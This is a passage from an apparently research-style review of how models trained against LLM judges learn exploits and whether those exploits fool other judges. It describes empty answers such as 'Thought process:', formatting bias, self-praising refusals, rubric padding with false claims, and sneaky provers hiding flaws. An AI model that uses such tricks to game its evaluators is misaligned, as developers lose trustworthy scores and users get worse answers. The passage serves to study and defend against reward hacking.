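A shared bias makes transfer possible, but a model can exploit it only if it can push its outputs further in the favored direction without losing points for something else. Many biases allow only small gains. Xu and colleagues tested seven judges with seven kinds of surface cue, each in a favorable and an unfavorable form. Unfavorable cues lowered every judge's average score, by 0.36 to 0.94 points out of 10. Favorable cues raised it by only 0.02 to 0.24 points, even though that average leaves out two kinds that backfired. A model can avoid the penalties, for example by not hedging, but it can gain nothing more from that cue once the hedges are gone.

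A different favorable cue, a closing statement that the response had been carefully revised, worked much better. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 0.41 to 1.15 points, depending on the benchmark. Any model can easily add such a sentence to any answer, right or wrong. A claim that most reviewers had liked the answer was just as easy to add, but it lowered the same judge's scores. Training would therefore favor the first claim and discourage the second, provided the model sometimes produced both to begin with.

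A model can pad an answer with much more than a single sentence, but judges score padding differently. A model trained to score well with Llama 3.3 70B might keep adding text that Claude Sonnet 4 would give no extra credit for or even mark down. Invented citations are more worrying because a model can add them to almost any claim, and a judge that can't look them up has no direct way to reject them. They might still fail with a judge that can recognize the claim as false.

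If a model and its judge come from the same family, self-preference already favors the model's ordinary answers before training starts. The transfer ratio counts only increases in wrongful acceptance, so it would not include this advantage even if a second judge from the same family had the same preference.

Formatting may be the easiest of these biases to exploit, because it can be changed without changing the content. When Soumik showed five judges the same content with and without markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type), all five favored the formatted version. Their bias scores ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four of the five were at least +0.40. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on average, so it was not clearly easier to read. The model that Su trained against GPT-4o started adding headers and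 bullet points.

Even so, formatting rarely rescued an answer that the judge could tell was wrong. Yin and colleagues gave wrong maths answers professional formatting and left the right ones plain, and their three judges still chose the right answer 97.6%, 95.2% and 91.2% of the time. Formatting can sway a judge most on questions where the judge can't tell which answer is right, and models that are similar by Goel's measure tend to fail on the same questions.

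## Exploits that stop working on a stronger judge

Some exploits are so crude that any attentive reader would reject them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training run that collapsed because of such an exploit. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with the correct answer and marked whether they matched. The model being trained stopped solving the problems and wrote only a few words, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct.

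### Empty answers that judges accept

Researchers gave 12 judges ten responses that contained no answer, including a blank space, a colon and "Let's solve this problem step by step." They used five sets of questions and counted every acceptance as a false positive. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of the responses, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. A model that had learned to write "Solution" for Qwen2.5-72B would lose most of its score if GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet or o1 graded it instead.

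Which judge is stronger depends on the exploit, though. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." 53.6% of the time and Claude 6.4%. On the harder problems of MATH, Claude accepted a blank space 57.7% of the time and GPT-4o 29.0%.

A judge's size doesn't predict whether it will resist an exploit either. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6% of the empty responses, about a fifth of the rate for the 72B version, even though the larger model agreed better with human graders on ordinary answers (a kappa of 0.88 against 0.80). Perhaps large judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare their own answer, instead of the response, with the reference. In support of this, leaving the question out of the prompt cut the 72B model's average false-positive rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero, but on a set of open-ended questions the rate only fell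 from 62.3% to 50.1%.

The prompt may also explain why two sets of results conflict. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tried 13 kinds of trick answer, including lone symbols and gibberish, on Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted only 1.2% on average. The paper's prompt for general models left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsensical answers. The tricks and the problems differed too, but two evaluators can probably run on the same model without sharing an exploit.

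Developers can remove this weakness once they know about it. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them as wrong and added them to a judge's training data. The added data included none of the ten test responses. The resulting 7B judge accepted each of the ten at most 2.9% of the time on every question set, and it agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did.

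*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) reports that text planted to sway a judge also transfers less well from open models to frontier models than between open models.

### Which exploit the model learns

Lyu and colleagues measured how often seven judges accepted each of their 14 tricks on 471 maths problems. The table shows results for two of the tricks and five of the judges. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones, measured on ordinary responses.

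| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Accepts "{" | Accepts "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 97.9% | 63% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 93.3% | 13% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.7% | 69% | 86% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | not measured | 84.7% | 3.2% |
| xVerify-0.5B | 98.5% | at most 0.4% | at most 0.4% |

Qwen2.5-7B accepts "Thought process:" on most problems, while xVerify accepts none of the 14 tricks on more than 0.4%, even though the two judges are almost equally accurate on ordinary answers. xVerify is the smallest of the seven judges. It gives its verdict directly, while most of the others write out some reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that a trick can steer this reasoning. When they used a larger version of xVerify as the reward in training, the average score it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, with no sign of exploitation.

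The table also shows that the transfer ratio between two judges depends on the trick. Suppose neither judge accepts a model's wrong answers at first, and the model then trains against R1-Distill-Verifier until all its wrong answers consist of one trick. The transfer ratio to Qwen3.6-35B is about 1.3 (84.7 / 63) if that trick is "{", but about 0.05 if it is "Thought process:". To predict whether the second judge will catch the exploit, one has to know which trick the model will learn.

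Lyu and colleagues predict this with a score they call exposure, the expected number of rewarded uses of a trick in each training step:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

In one run with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the model wrote 256 responses per step. Before training, 2.46% of its responses were "{" and 0.66% were "Thought process:". The judge accepted "{" 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time. The exposure, meaning the expected number of accepted responses per step, was about 4.3 for "{" (256 × 0.0246 × 0.69) and 1.5 for "Thought process:" (256 × 0.0066 × 0.86). "{" took hold first, at step 40, although the judge was less likely to accept it.

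Exposure correctly identified the first exploit in all 12 main runs where one took hold. Lyu and colleagues then ran six more, including the one above, with only two tricks seeded in each and the prediction from exposure recorded before training. The prediction was correct in all six. Predictions based on the judge's acceptance rate alone would have been correct in two, and those based on the model's habits alone in four.

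Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In the run above, "Thought process:" began to spread at step 50 and had replaced "{" by step 300. The training method rewards a response for scoring higher than the others written for the same problem. Once most responses are "{", which the judge accepts 69% of the time, "Thought process:" has an advantage because the judge accepts it 86% of the time. Going by its acceptance rates, Qwen3.6-35B would have missed most of the exploits while "{" was dominant and caught nearly all of them at the end. Whether a second evaluator catches the exploits can therefore depend on when the developer stops training.

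Whether an exploit appears depends on the model as well as the judge, which helps explain a result that puzzled Huang and colleagues. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B into a more accurate judge, R1-Distill-Verifier, and trained a model against each judge. After about 450 steps, the model trained against the fine-tuned judge began to answer with lone symbols or gibberish. Its reward surged while GPT-4o's score for it fell, so the exploits did not transfer to GPT-4o. In tests, the original judge had accepted lone symbols and similar answers 23.6% of the time and the fine-tuned judge 29.5%, yet the model trained against the original judge never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspected that the model was too weak to do so. When Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison on hard problems, their model exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original judge in one,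 the only run in which any trick's exposure to the original judge was high enough.

Some exploits are also hard to produce. When Wang and colleagues added known biases to a judge, the model never exploited a bonus for blessings in an instruction-following task or a bonus for a particular format in a medical task. They suspect that it too rarely produced either by chance. It did learn to exploit the format bonus in the instruction-following task, but slowly. When asked directly for the format, the model produced it 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other rewarded habits. Raising the bonus did not speed up the habit's later spread.

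Question difficulty also matters. In Lyu's main runs, exploits took hold only on hard problems, where most honest attempts earn nothing and an accepted trick therefore scores higher than most other attempts. The same trick earned about 2.6 times as much credit on hard problems as on easy ones.

The main weakness of this evidence is that Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks. Before they did, only 19 of the model's 174,760 responses used any of them, and three control runs without planted tricks produced no exploitation. They also tested only one small model. A larger model may find exploits that nobody has listed, and exposure can't be calculated for those. Blocking a known trick may not help much. When the team added a rule rejecting the winning trick, another took hold only 10 or 20 steps later than the first had. A developer who blocks an exploit because a second judge caught it could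 therefore end up with one that the second judge accepts.

### Credit that a panel of stronger judges rejects

Exploits in medical or scientific answers are less obvious than a lone bracket. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one for each subject. The judge graded each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for that question, and the reward was the share of the total weight that the judge credited. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of a reference panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% of the criteria in each subject but cost much more to run.

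The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and it had no role in training. Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had credited since the previous check but not before, and asked how many of them the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

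If the training judge newly credits criteria worth 100 points and all three panel members reject criteria worth 39 of those points, the rate is 39%. Counting only new credit excludes criteria the judge already credited at the previous check, so the rate focuses on what the model is currently learning from training.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
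| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, no panel member accepted about two thirds of the newly credited weight. The remaining third, which at least one member accepted, could include both real improvements and exploits that transferred. The larger 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5 also started near 39% with the weak judge and climbed by about 25 points.

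Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept almost all of its gains. Yang and colleagues, who also trained against GPT-4o-mini, found that nearly all of its mistakes were giving credit that wasn't deserved. Late in their medical run, about 40% of all criteria were credited by GPT-4o-mini but rejected by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The reverse happened for at most 3.1% of criteria at the checkpoint the team examined in detail. In their science run, the score Claude gave fell about 22 points from its peak.

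The 15–21% for the strong judge is harder to interpret. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical experts on a separate set of answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did (a macro-F1 of 80.2, against 79.7 to 80.9). The weak judge scored 76.3. Some of the credit that the strong judge gave and the panel rejected may therefore have been deserved. Each combination of subject and judge also had only one training run, so it isn't clear how much the rates would vary between runs.

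The team sorted all 53,447 cases of rejected credit by the kind of mistake the training judge had made. Three kinds were about equally common:

- The judge gave full credit for part of a requirement (36.0%). For example, a criterion asks for three symptoms and the answer gives two.
- The judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out (34.6%). A criterion might ask for a warning to stop taking a drug, when the answer only mentions its side effects.
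- The judge accepted something related in place of what the criterion asked for (29.4%), such as a general discussion of a treatment instead of a specific claim about it.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this to mean that the mistakes come from the difficulty of checking a rubric, not from the blind spots of a particular model. If so, the strong judge has the same kinds of weakness but is harder to exploit. The similar proportions don't show that the same answers would fool both judges, because the cases came from separate training runs. Also, models sorted the mistakes into types, and one of them, GPT-5.4, was on the panel.

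Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that does not require a second judge. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when the model could no longer see the rubric. This gap should shrink as training teaches the model to meet the criteria without seeing them. When the model was trained with the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end of training. But the method takes the rubric as its standard, so it can't detect problems with the rubric.

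### How a shared rubric carries an exploit

The rubric turned out to be a problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel members compare the original model's answers to 500 questions with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without them.

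Both comparisons used the same judges and answers, so the difference came from the instructions. The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model had become worse.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
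| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, averaging 5,778 characters against 2,086, and contained more false claims. Of the rubrics' weight, 90.2% rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, and only 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. It is easy to list the facts a good answer should contain, but there are too many ways to be wrong or long-winded to list them all.

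One criterion, for instance, requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. Any competent judge will give credit for that statement, even if the next three sentences are false. A model can therefore raise its score by adding more claims, and a stronger judge that applies the same rubric correctly will still reward this.

In the additive model, any flaw that the rubric fails to penalize is part of C, the error shared by every judge using that rubric. The judges share this error even if their training data and preferences differ. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Claude removes the mistakes GPT-4o-mini makes in applying the rubric, but not the mistakes in the rubric itself. An evaluator consists of a model and its instructions, so a second evaluator with a different model but the same rubric is only partly independent of the first.

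The exploitation rates have the same limitation, because the panel measured them using the training rubrics. The 15–21% for the strong judge therefore excludes answers that met the criteria while getting worse in other ways. Exploits of the rubric transferred to all three panel members and counted as improvement.

The instructions for judging without a rubric probably increased the preference for the original model, because they asked for ratings of conciseness and relevance and told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. However, the warning about long lists is reasonable for medical advice, and some of the judges otherwise favor longer answers, so their preference for the shorter ones is less likely to be an ordinary length bias. No human readers compared the answers, and the link between the rubrics' emphasis on inclusion and the decline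 in quality is only a correlation.

HealthBench offers some further support for that link. Its rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding errors and other faults, compared with 8.6% in the training rubrics. The panel compared the two models' answers to HealthBench questions both with and without a rubric. Where both comparisons produced a winner, they agreed on 58.5% of the questions, compared with 27.8% on the original medical questions. The trained model's overall rating also fell by less, 0.24 points instead of 1.02. The two sets contain different questions, so the balance of the rubrics may not be the only cause of these differences.

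Training with a stronger judge still prevented more than half of the decline in both medicine and science. When GPT-5.4 rated the models without a rubric, the medical model's overall score fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. The rubric may account for much of the remaining decline.

Changing the criteria during training can make a rubric harder to exploit. Yang and colleagues point out that many rubrics repeat generic criteria such as "well-organized", so a model that learns to open every answer with bullet points can earn credit on nearly every question. Late in their science run, the model was filling its answers with repeated headers and placeholder lists until it reached the length limit. They then removed a random 30 to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that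 the model couldn't rely on any one of them. With half removed, Claude's average score late in training was 57.4% instead of 50.4% in science and 30.1% instead of 28.2% in medicine. The scores still declined after their peak, but more slowly. Removing criteria also can't add a penalty that the rubric never contained. A second judge would need to use different criteria, or judge without any, to catch the padded and inaccurate answers in Mahmoud's experiment.

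## Exploits that fool judges they were not tuned on

A judge that rejects a lone "{" may still accept a fluent solution with one wrong sum. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, gives an example from a small model that was being trained with Qwen2.5-7B as its judge. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the question asked for the total. The model correctly worked out 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then added the three numbers up to 31 instead of 41. Qwen accepted the answer. Any judge that doesn't redo the sum might accept it too, because the answer doesn't rely on a preference specific to Qwen.

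### A model trained on its own verdicts

The largest set of measurements comes from Zhou, in the experiment where a judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20. Qwen3-4B played both parts:

1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school maths questions.
2. The same model, acting as the judge, scored each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct one. A score of 0.5 or more counted as acceptance.
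3. Training paired an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same question and made the model more likely to write the accepted one.
4. The process then ran a second time.

Zhou had four other judges, whose verdicts were not used in training, score the model's answers to 1,319 test questions. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in the most conservative of three training runs. The last two columns are calculated from those shares.

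| Judge | Before | After | Transfer ratio | Rise as a share of the room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 65.1% | 90.6% | – | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.35 | 17% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.60 | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 0.97 | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.77 | 46% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after the training. Going by the transfer ratio, the exploits carried over almost completely to Qwen3-8B and least to Llama. But Gemma already accepted 76.4% of wrong answers, so its rate could rise by at most 23.6 points and its ratio could not have exceeded 0.93. The last column uses a measure from Wang that corrects for this:

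(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

By this measure, Gemma was more vulnerable than both of the larger Qwen judges, even though it comes from a different company. Choosing a judge from another family therefore gave some protection with Llama but hardly any with Gemma.

The published figures imply that Llama accepted 75% of right answers before the training and 65% after it, while the other judges' rates changed by less than two points. Perhaps something in the tuned model's writing made Llama less likely to accept its answers, even as the errors became more convincing. If so, Llama's low ratio understates how well the errors transferred.

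Zhou's explanation is that a judge without the correct answer can only assess how plausible an answer looks. If every judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer that looks more plausible, then training that makes errors more plausible will raise every judge's false-positive rate. In the additive model, plausibility is a large part of C. Consistent with this explanation, the wrong answers that the source judge accepted after training were tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic, and they were shorter on average than before. In 255 cases, Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accepted the answer given after training but had not all accepted the earlier one. None of the three had accepted the earlier answer in 117 of these cases, so training did more than push borderline errors over the threshold.

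Qwen3-4B showed this weakness despite being able to solve 93% of these problems alone, and its false-positive rate fell to about 1% when it had to commit to its own answer before comparing. The judges had only 256 tokens for a verdict and seem to have shared the same instructions, so some of the shared error may come from how Zhou asked for verdicts, much as a shared rubric exposed all three of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel members to the same exploits.

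### The control, the low-accuracy setting and the other tasks

When Zhou rewarded the judge's approval, the pass rate rose by 0.14 and accuracy did not change. Rewarding exact matches instead raised accuracy by 0.03 and changed the gap between pass rate and accuracy by less than 0.01, so further training alone didn't inflate the pass rate.

Zhou switched off the model's reasoning to keep accuracy low, which left plenty of errors to disguise. The gap between a judge's pass rate and the true accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, because no pass rate exceeds 100%. When the models reasoned step by step and started at 76 to 88% accuracy, the gap was only 9 to 13 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the model started at 89% and the judge slightly underestimated its accuracy.

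High model accuracy limits the number of possible exploits, but it doesn't make each one easier to spot. In the one run that tested step-by-step reasoning on unfamiliar maths questions, the judge still accepted 54% of the remaining wrong answers after training. All the transfer ratios above come from the low-accuracy setting, and it's unclear whether they would hold for the rarer errors of a more accurate model.

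Zhou also repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge. Gemma's false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82% in three of five runs, and the other two produced no exploitation. Qwen3-4B then judged the answers from three of the runs. Its false-positive rate rose from 34.5% to 61.7% and 63.8% on the two that had exploited Gemma, and fell slightly, to 31.0%, on one that had not. The transfer ratios were therefore about 1 or higher, compared with 0.60 in the opposite direction. This does not necessarily mean that Gemma's exploits are more general, because Qwen's false-positive rate started much lower and had more room to rise. The run without exploitation serves as a comparison, since it had the same training but did not raise either judge's false-positive rate.

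The evidence from code is weaker. Qwen3-1.7B wrote programs, and hidden tests determined which were wrong. Before any tuning, Qwen3-1.7B accepted 44.5% of the wrong programs, Gemma 60.0% and Qwen3-8B 25.7%, so this leniency is not evidence of transfer. With best-of-16 selection, the gap between judged and real pass rates reached 0.378 with Qwen3-8B as the judge and 0.522 with Gemma. This shows that selection can exploit several judges separately, but because each judge assessed the program it had picked itself, it doesn't show whether that program would fool another judge.

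The wording of the judge's prompt greatly affected its scores for code. Llama scored the programs it selected 0.106 too low with a strict prompt and 0.722 too high with a lenient one. A second evaluator's resistance to an exploit can depend as much on its prompt as on its model.

### Errors learned from a separate judge

A model that judges itself is a special case, because it may accept an error for the same reason it made it. Wang avoided this by training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against separate, fixed judges. The models wrote out full solutions and started at 33% and 61% accuracy, respectively.

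Training still raised the judge's acceptance rate in all 11 combinations of model and judge where Wang recorded it. Average accuracy on held-out questions never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 combinations tested. In one of the worst cases, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%, while the judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B, came to accept nearly all of its answers.

Wang then had Llama-3.2-3B score wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges, using the measure in the last column of the table above. Answers that had fooled the weakest judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B, hardly fooled Llama. The values were 5% for the smaller model and −18% for the larger one. The negative value means that Llama accepted these answers less often than ordinary wrong ones. Answers that had fooled the 3B and 7B Qwen judges fooled Llama more, at 7 to 36%. Zhou's 17% for a larger Llama judge falls within that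 range.

Llama resisted the first group because its weaknesses were different from Qwen2.5-1.5B's. It was only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the smaller model's untuned answers, Llama scored a random right answer above a random wrong one 76% of the time, compared with 74% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The weak judge's exploits therefore seem to have relied mostly on private error, while the stronger judges' exploits relied somewhat more on shared error.

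This comparison has only one second judge, and the lowest value for the stronger judges (7%) is barely above the highest for the weak one (5%). The 7B figures are also too high, because the automatic checker marked some correct answers wrong. The kinds of mistake did not explain the difference, because about a quarter of the sampled answers contained an arithmetic slip whichever Qwen judge the model had trained against, and most of the rest had a wrong plan.

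### Open-ended answers

Outside maths, tuned answers can get higher scores from several judges without becoming better. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Alazraki, Tan and colleagues trained one model to write instructions for another, and rewarded it when the second model's answers scored well with the judge Command R+. On a benchmark of open-ended questions, one model's average score from Command R+ rose by 0.64 points on a 10-point scale. Its scores from three judges not used in training rose by about half to three quarters as much: 0.49 points with GPT-3.5, 0.42 with Claude Haiku and 0.31 with GPT-4o-mini.

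Human experts who did not know which answers were tuned gave the tuned ones an average rating of 6.24 and the untuned ones 6.22. Averaged over three models, accuracy on maths and reasoning questions was 44.2% with the tuning and 45.9% without it. The tuned answers had clearer headings and more orderly steps, and Alazraki and colleagues suspect that this layout alone earned the extra points. That would fit Soumik's finding of a preference for formatting in all five judges he tested.

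On Arena-Hard, the gain was 3.5 points with Command R+ as the judge and 1.2 with GPT-4, so even there about a third of the gain carried over to another company's judge.

### Judges trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b

Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence on why only some exploits transfer, because they changed how the source judge learned to judge. Their "gold-standard" judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

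1. gpt-oss-120b gave scores from 0 to 9 to about 164,000 responses that various models had written.
2. Small Qwen3 models learned from these scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to give only the score. The distilled judges also learned to reproduce the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b had written before each score, and then had a round of reinforcement learning.
3. Each small judge supplied the reward for training three other models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B.
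4. gpt-oss-120b scored the trained models' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

Given enough training, almost every model earned close to the top score from its own small judge. When that judge was a non-reasoning model, the score from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then collapsed. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the original model did not prevent it either. When the small judge was a distilled 4B or 8B model, the score from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply.

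The sudden rise came from an exploit. The Llama model trained with the distilled 4B judge had learned to answer with self-praising refusals, which it used consistently in the 100 outputs the team read. The judging instructions already warned about responses written to win a high score. The team rewrote the instructions to target this trick, but gpt-oss-120b was still fooled.

The second evaluator, GPT-4.1, compared the Llama model's responses with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena-Hard's 250 creative-writing prompts and gave the Llama model 89.6%. Of the models listed, only OpenAI's o3 scored higher, with 92.4%. On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, the Llama model scored 39.1%, still above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 27.4%. The exploit still worked even though the judge, the prompts and the scoring method had all changed (Arena-Hard compares two responses instead of scoring one).

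A second Llama model, trained with a distilled judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. It had learned a different trick, which also misled the judge about what the user wanted. Neither result gives a transfer ratio, because the benchmark has no score for the untuned Llama model and no ground-truth check.

### Agreement on ordinary outputs does not predict transfer

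A developer might expect exploits tuned on a small judge to fool gpt-oss-120b if the two judges usually agree. Liu and colleagues measured agreement on 738 responses using Krippendorff's alpha, scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Did high scores carry over to gpt-oss-120b? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
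| 14B, no reasoning, given gpt-oss-120b's rubrics | 89.7 | No |
| 4B, reasoning but not distilled | 85.1 | No |
| 8B, reasoning but not distilled | 86.0 | No |
| 4B, distilled | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, distilled | 89.3 | Yes |
| 8B, distilled from medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | Partly |
| 8B, distilled from short reasoning | 79.9 | Mostly not |

The non-reasoning 14B judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly better than the distilled 4B judge did, yet only the exploits tuned on the 4B judge worked on gpt-oss-120b. Exploits tuned on the judge with the highest agreement, 89.7, failed.

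Other models had written the 738 responses, so agreement on them is little evidence about exploits that emerged only in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) makes the general point that benchmarks usually measure a reward model's accuracy on other models' outputs, which can mislead when the model in training writes something different. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a reward model has to be reliable on the outputs that optimization will produce, as well as on the comparisons it has already seen.

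Ordinary accuracy still helps predict how badly training will exploit the source judge. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, training exploited the more accurate judge far less. Wang found that judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less severely, with a rank correlation of −0.69 over the 12 combinations. The 95% interval ran from −0.94 to −0.14, so the relationship could be weak.

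Even there, two of Wang's judges were exceptions. Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-3B were equally good at separating the larger model's right and wrong answers before training, but by the end, training had used up 98% of the room that Qwen had left and 80% of Llama's. A large difference in accuracy is probably some evidence of which judge is safer to train on. A difference of two or three points, like most of those in Liu's table, is very weak evidence, and a high score is no evidence of whether the remaining exploits will fool another judge.

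### Shared reasoning and the rival explanations

The table suggests that exploits transferred when the small judge had learned to reason as gpt-oss-120b does. The closest comparison is between the two 4B judges. Both reasoned, and their agreement with gpt-oss-120b differed by less than one point, but only the distilled judge's exploits transferred. Exploits tuned on the 8B judge, which reasoned without distillation, also failed to transfer, so reasoning alone was not enough. Neither size nor the underlying model explains the difference, because the distilled 4B judge was smaller than the 14B judge and all the small judges were Qwen3 models.

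Giving a non-reasoning judge rubrics that gpt-oss-120b had written for each prompt was not enough, and exploits tuned on that judge still failed. Training a judge on shorter reasoning helped less than training it on the full reasoning, which averaged about 980 tokens. The 8B judge trained on 200-token reasoning had the same agreement as the distilled 4B judge, but its high scores carried over less well. Exploits tuned on a distilled 1.7B judge also eventually failed, so a judge may need to be large enough to learn from the reasoning.

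In the one verdict that the team printed in full, gpt-oss-120b accepted a policy that the Llama model had made up as genuine and concluded from it that refusing was correct. A judge trained on thousands of examples of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning could plausibly have picked up the same tendency to defer to stated policies. A model trained against that judge would then learn to exploit the weakness without access to gpt-oss-120b. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports a similar effect: distilling one model from another made prompts that broke the distilled model's safety rules more likely to work on the original.

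Longer search is a harder explanation to rule out. A non-reasoning judge may have crude weaknesses that a model finds early. Once all of the model's responses earn the top score, the training method has no differences left to reward, so the search ends. A distilled judge might lack those weaknesses, so the search would continue until the model found an exploit strong enough to fool almost any judge. The 700 to 1,000 steps before the sudden rise are consistent with this explanation, and so is Wang's finding that exploits of the stronger Qwen judges fooled Llama somewhat more often. However, larger non-reasoning judges also took longer to exploit, and the exploits that worked on them still failed on gpt-oss-120b. Nobody compared a distilled judge with an undistilled one that was equally hard to exploit.

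The model being trained also mattered, but only for part of the result. With the distilled judges, all three models earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b, so the choice of model doesn't explain why those exploits fooled it. On Arena-Hard, however, the models trained from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B scored lower than the Llama model, which the team attributes to differences between the starting models. Training against the same judge can therefore produce exploits that fool GPT-4.1 to different degrees, depending on the starting model.

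GPT-4.1 is also the main problem for the shared-reasoning explanation, since none of the small judges learned from it. The longer search may have found an exploit that works on most strong judges. Or GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b may have similar weaknesses because OpenAI made both, which would fit Kim and colleagues' finding that models from one company are more likely to make the same mistakes. Testing the Llama model's outputs on Claude or Gemini would help distinguish these two possibilities. A stronger test would be to distil one judge from gpt-oss-120b and another from a different company's model, then train against each for equally long. If shared reasoning is the cause, each set of exploits should work best on the teacher of the judge it was trained against.

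## From model judges to human readers

When Liu and colleagues read 100 of the Llama model's self-praising refusals, they recognized the trick that had fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. But they were looking for exploits and had as much time as they liked. Most people who rate or use a model's answers have less time and less reason to be suspicious, so they might accept more of what a model judge accepts.

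Only a few experiments have tuned text against a model judge and then shown it to people. In an early one, a 2023 study of sycophancy, crowdworkers sometimes preferred a false reply that a reward model had selected. Four more followed in 2024. Their models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4-Turbo, are far weaker than those of late 2026. Later studies have mostly tested either the tuning or human readers, but not both.

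### Wrong solutions written to fool a small verifier

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, set out to make a model's maths solutions easier for people to check. Their method at OpenAI used a large model, the prover, to write solutions to grade-school problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, to score how likely each solution was to be right. The prover had two roles, helpful and sneaky. In the sneaky role, its instructions told it to hide a subtle flaw in the solution. Each round of training had two phases:

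1. The verifier learned to score right solutions above wrong ones, using known answers as labels. After the first round, its examples included solutions from earlier provers.
2. The prover then trained against that verifier by reinforcement learning. It earned the most for solutions that the verifier scored highly and that fitted its role, which meant right solutions when helpful and wrong ones when sneaky.

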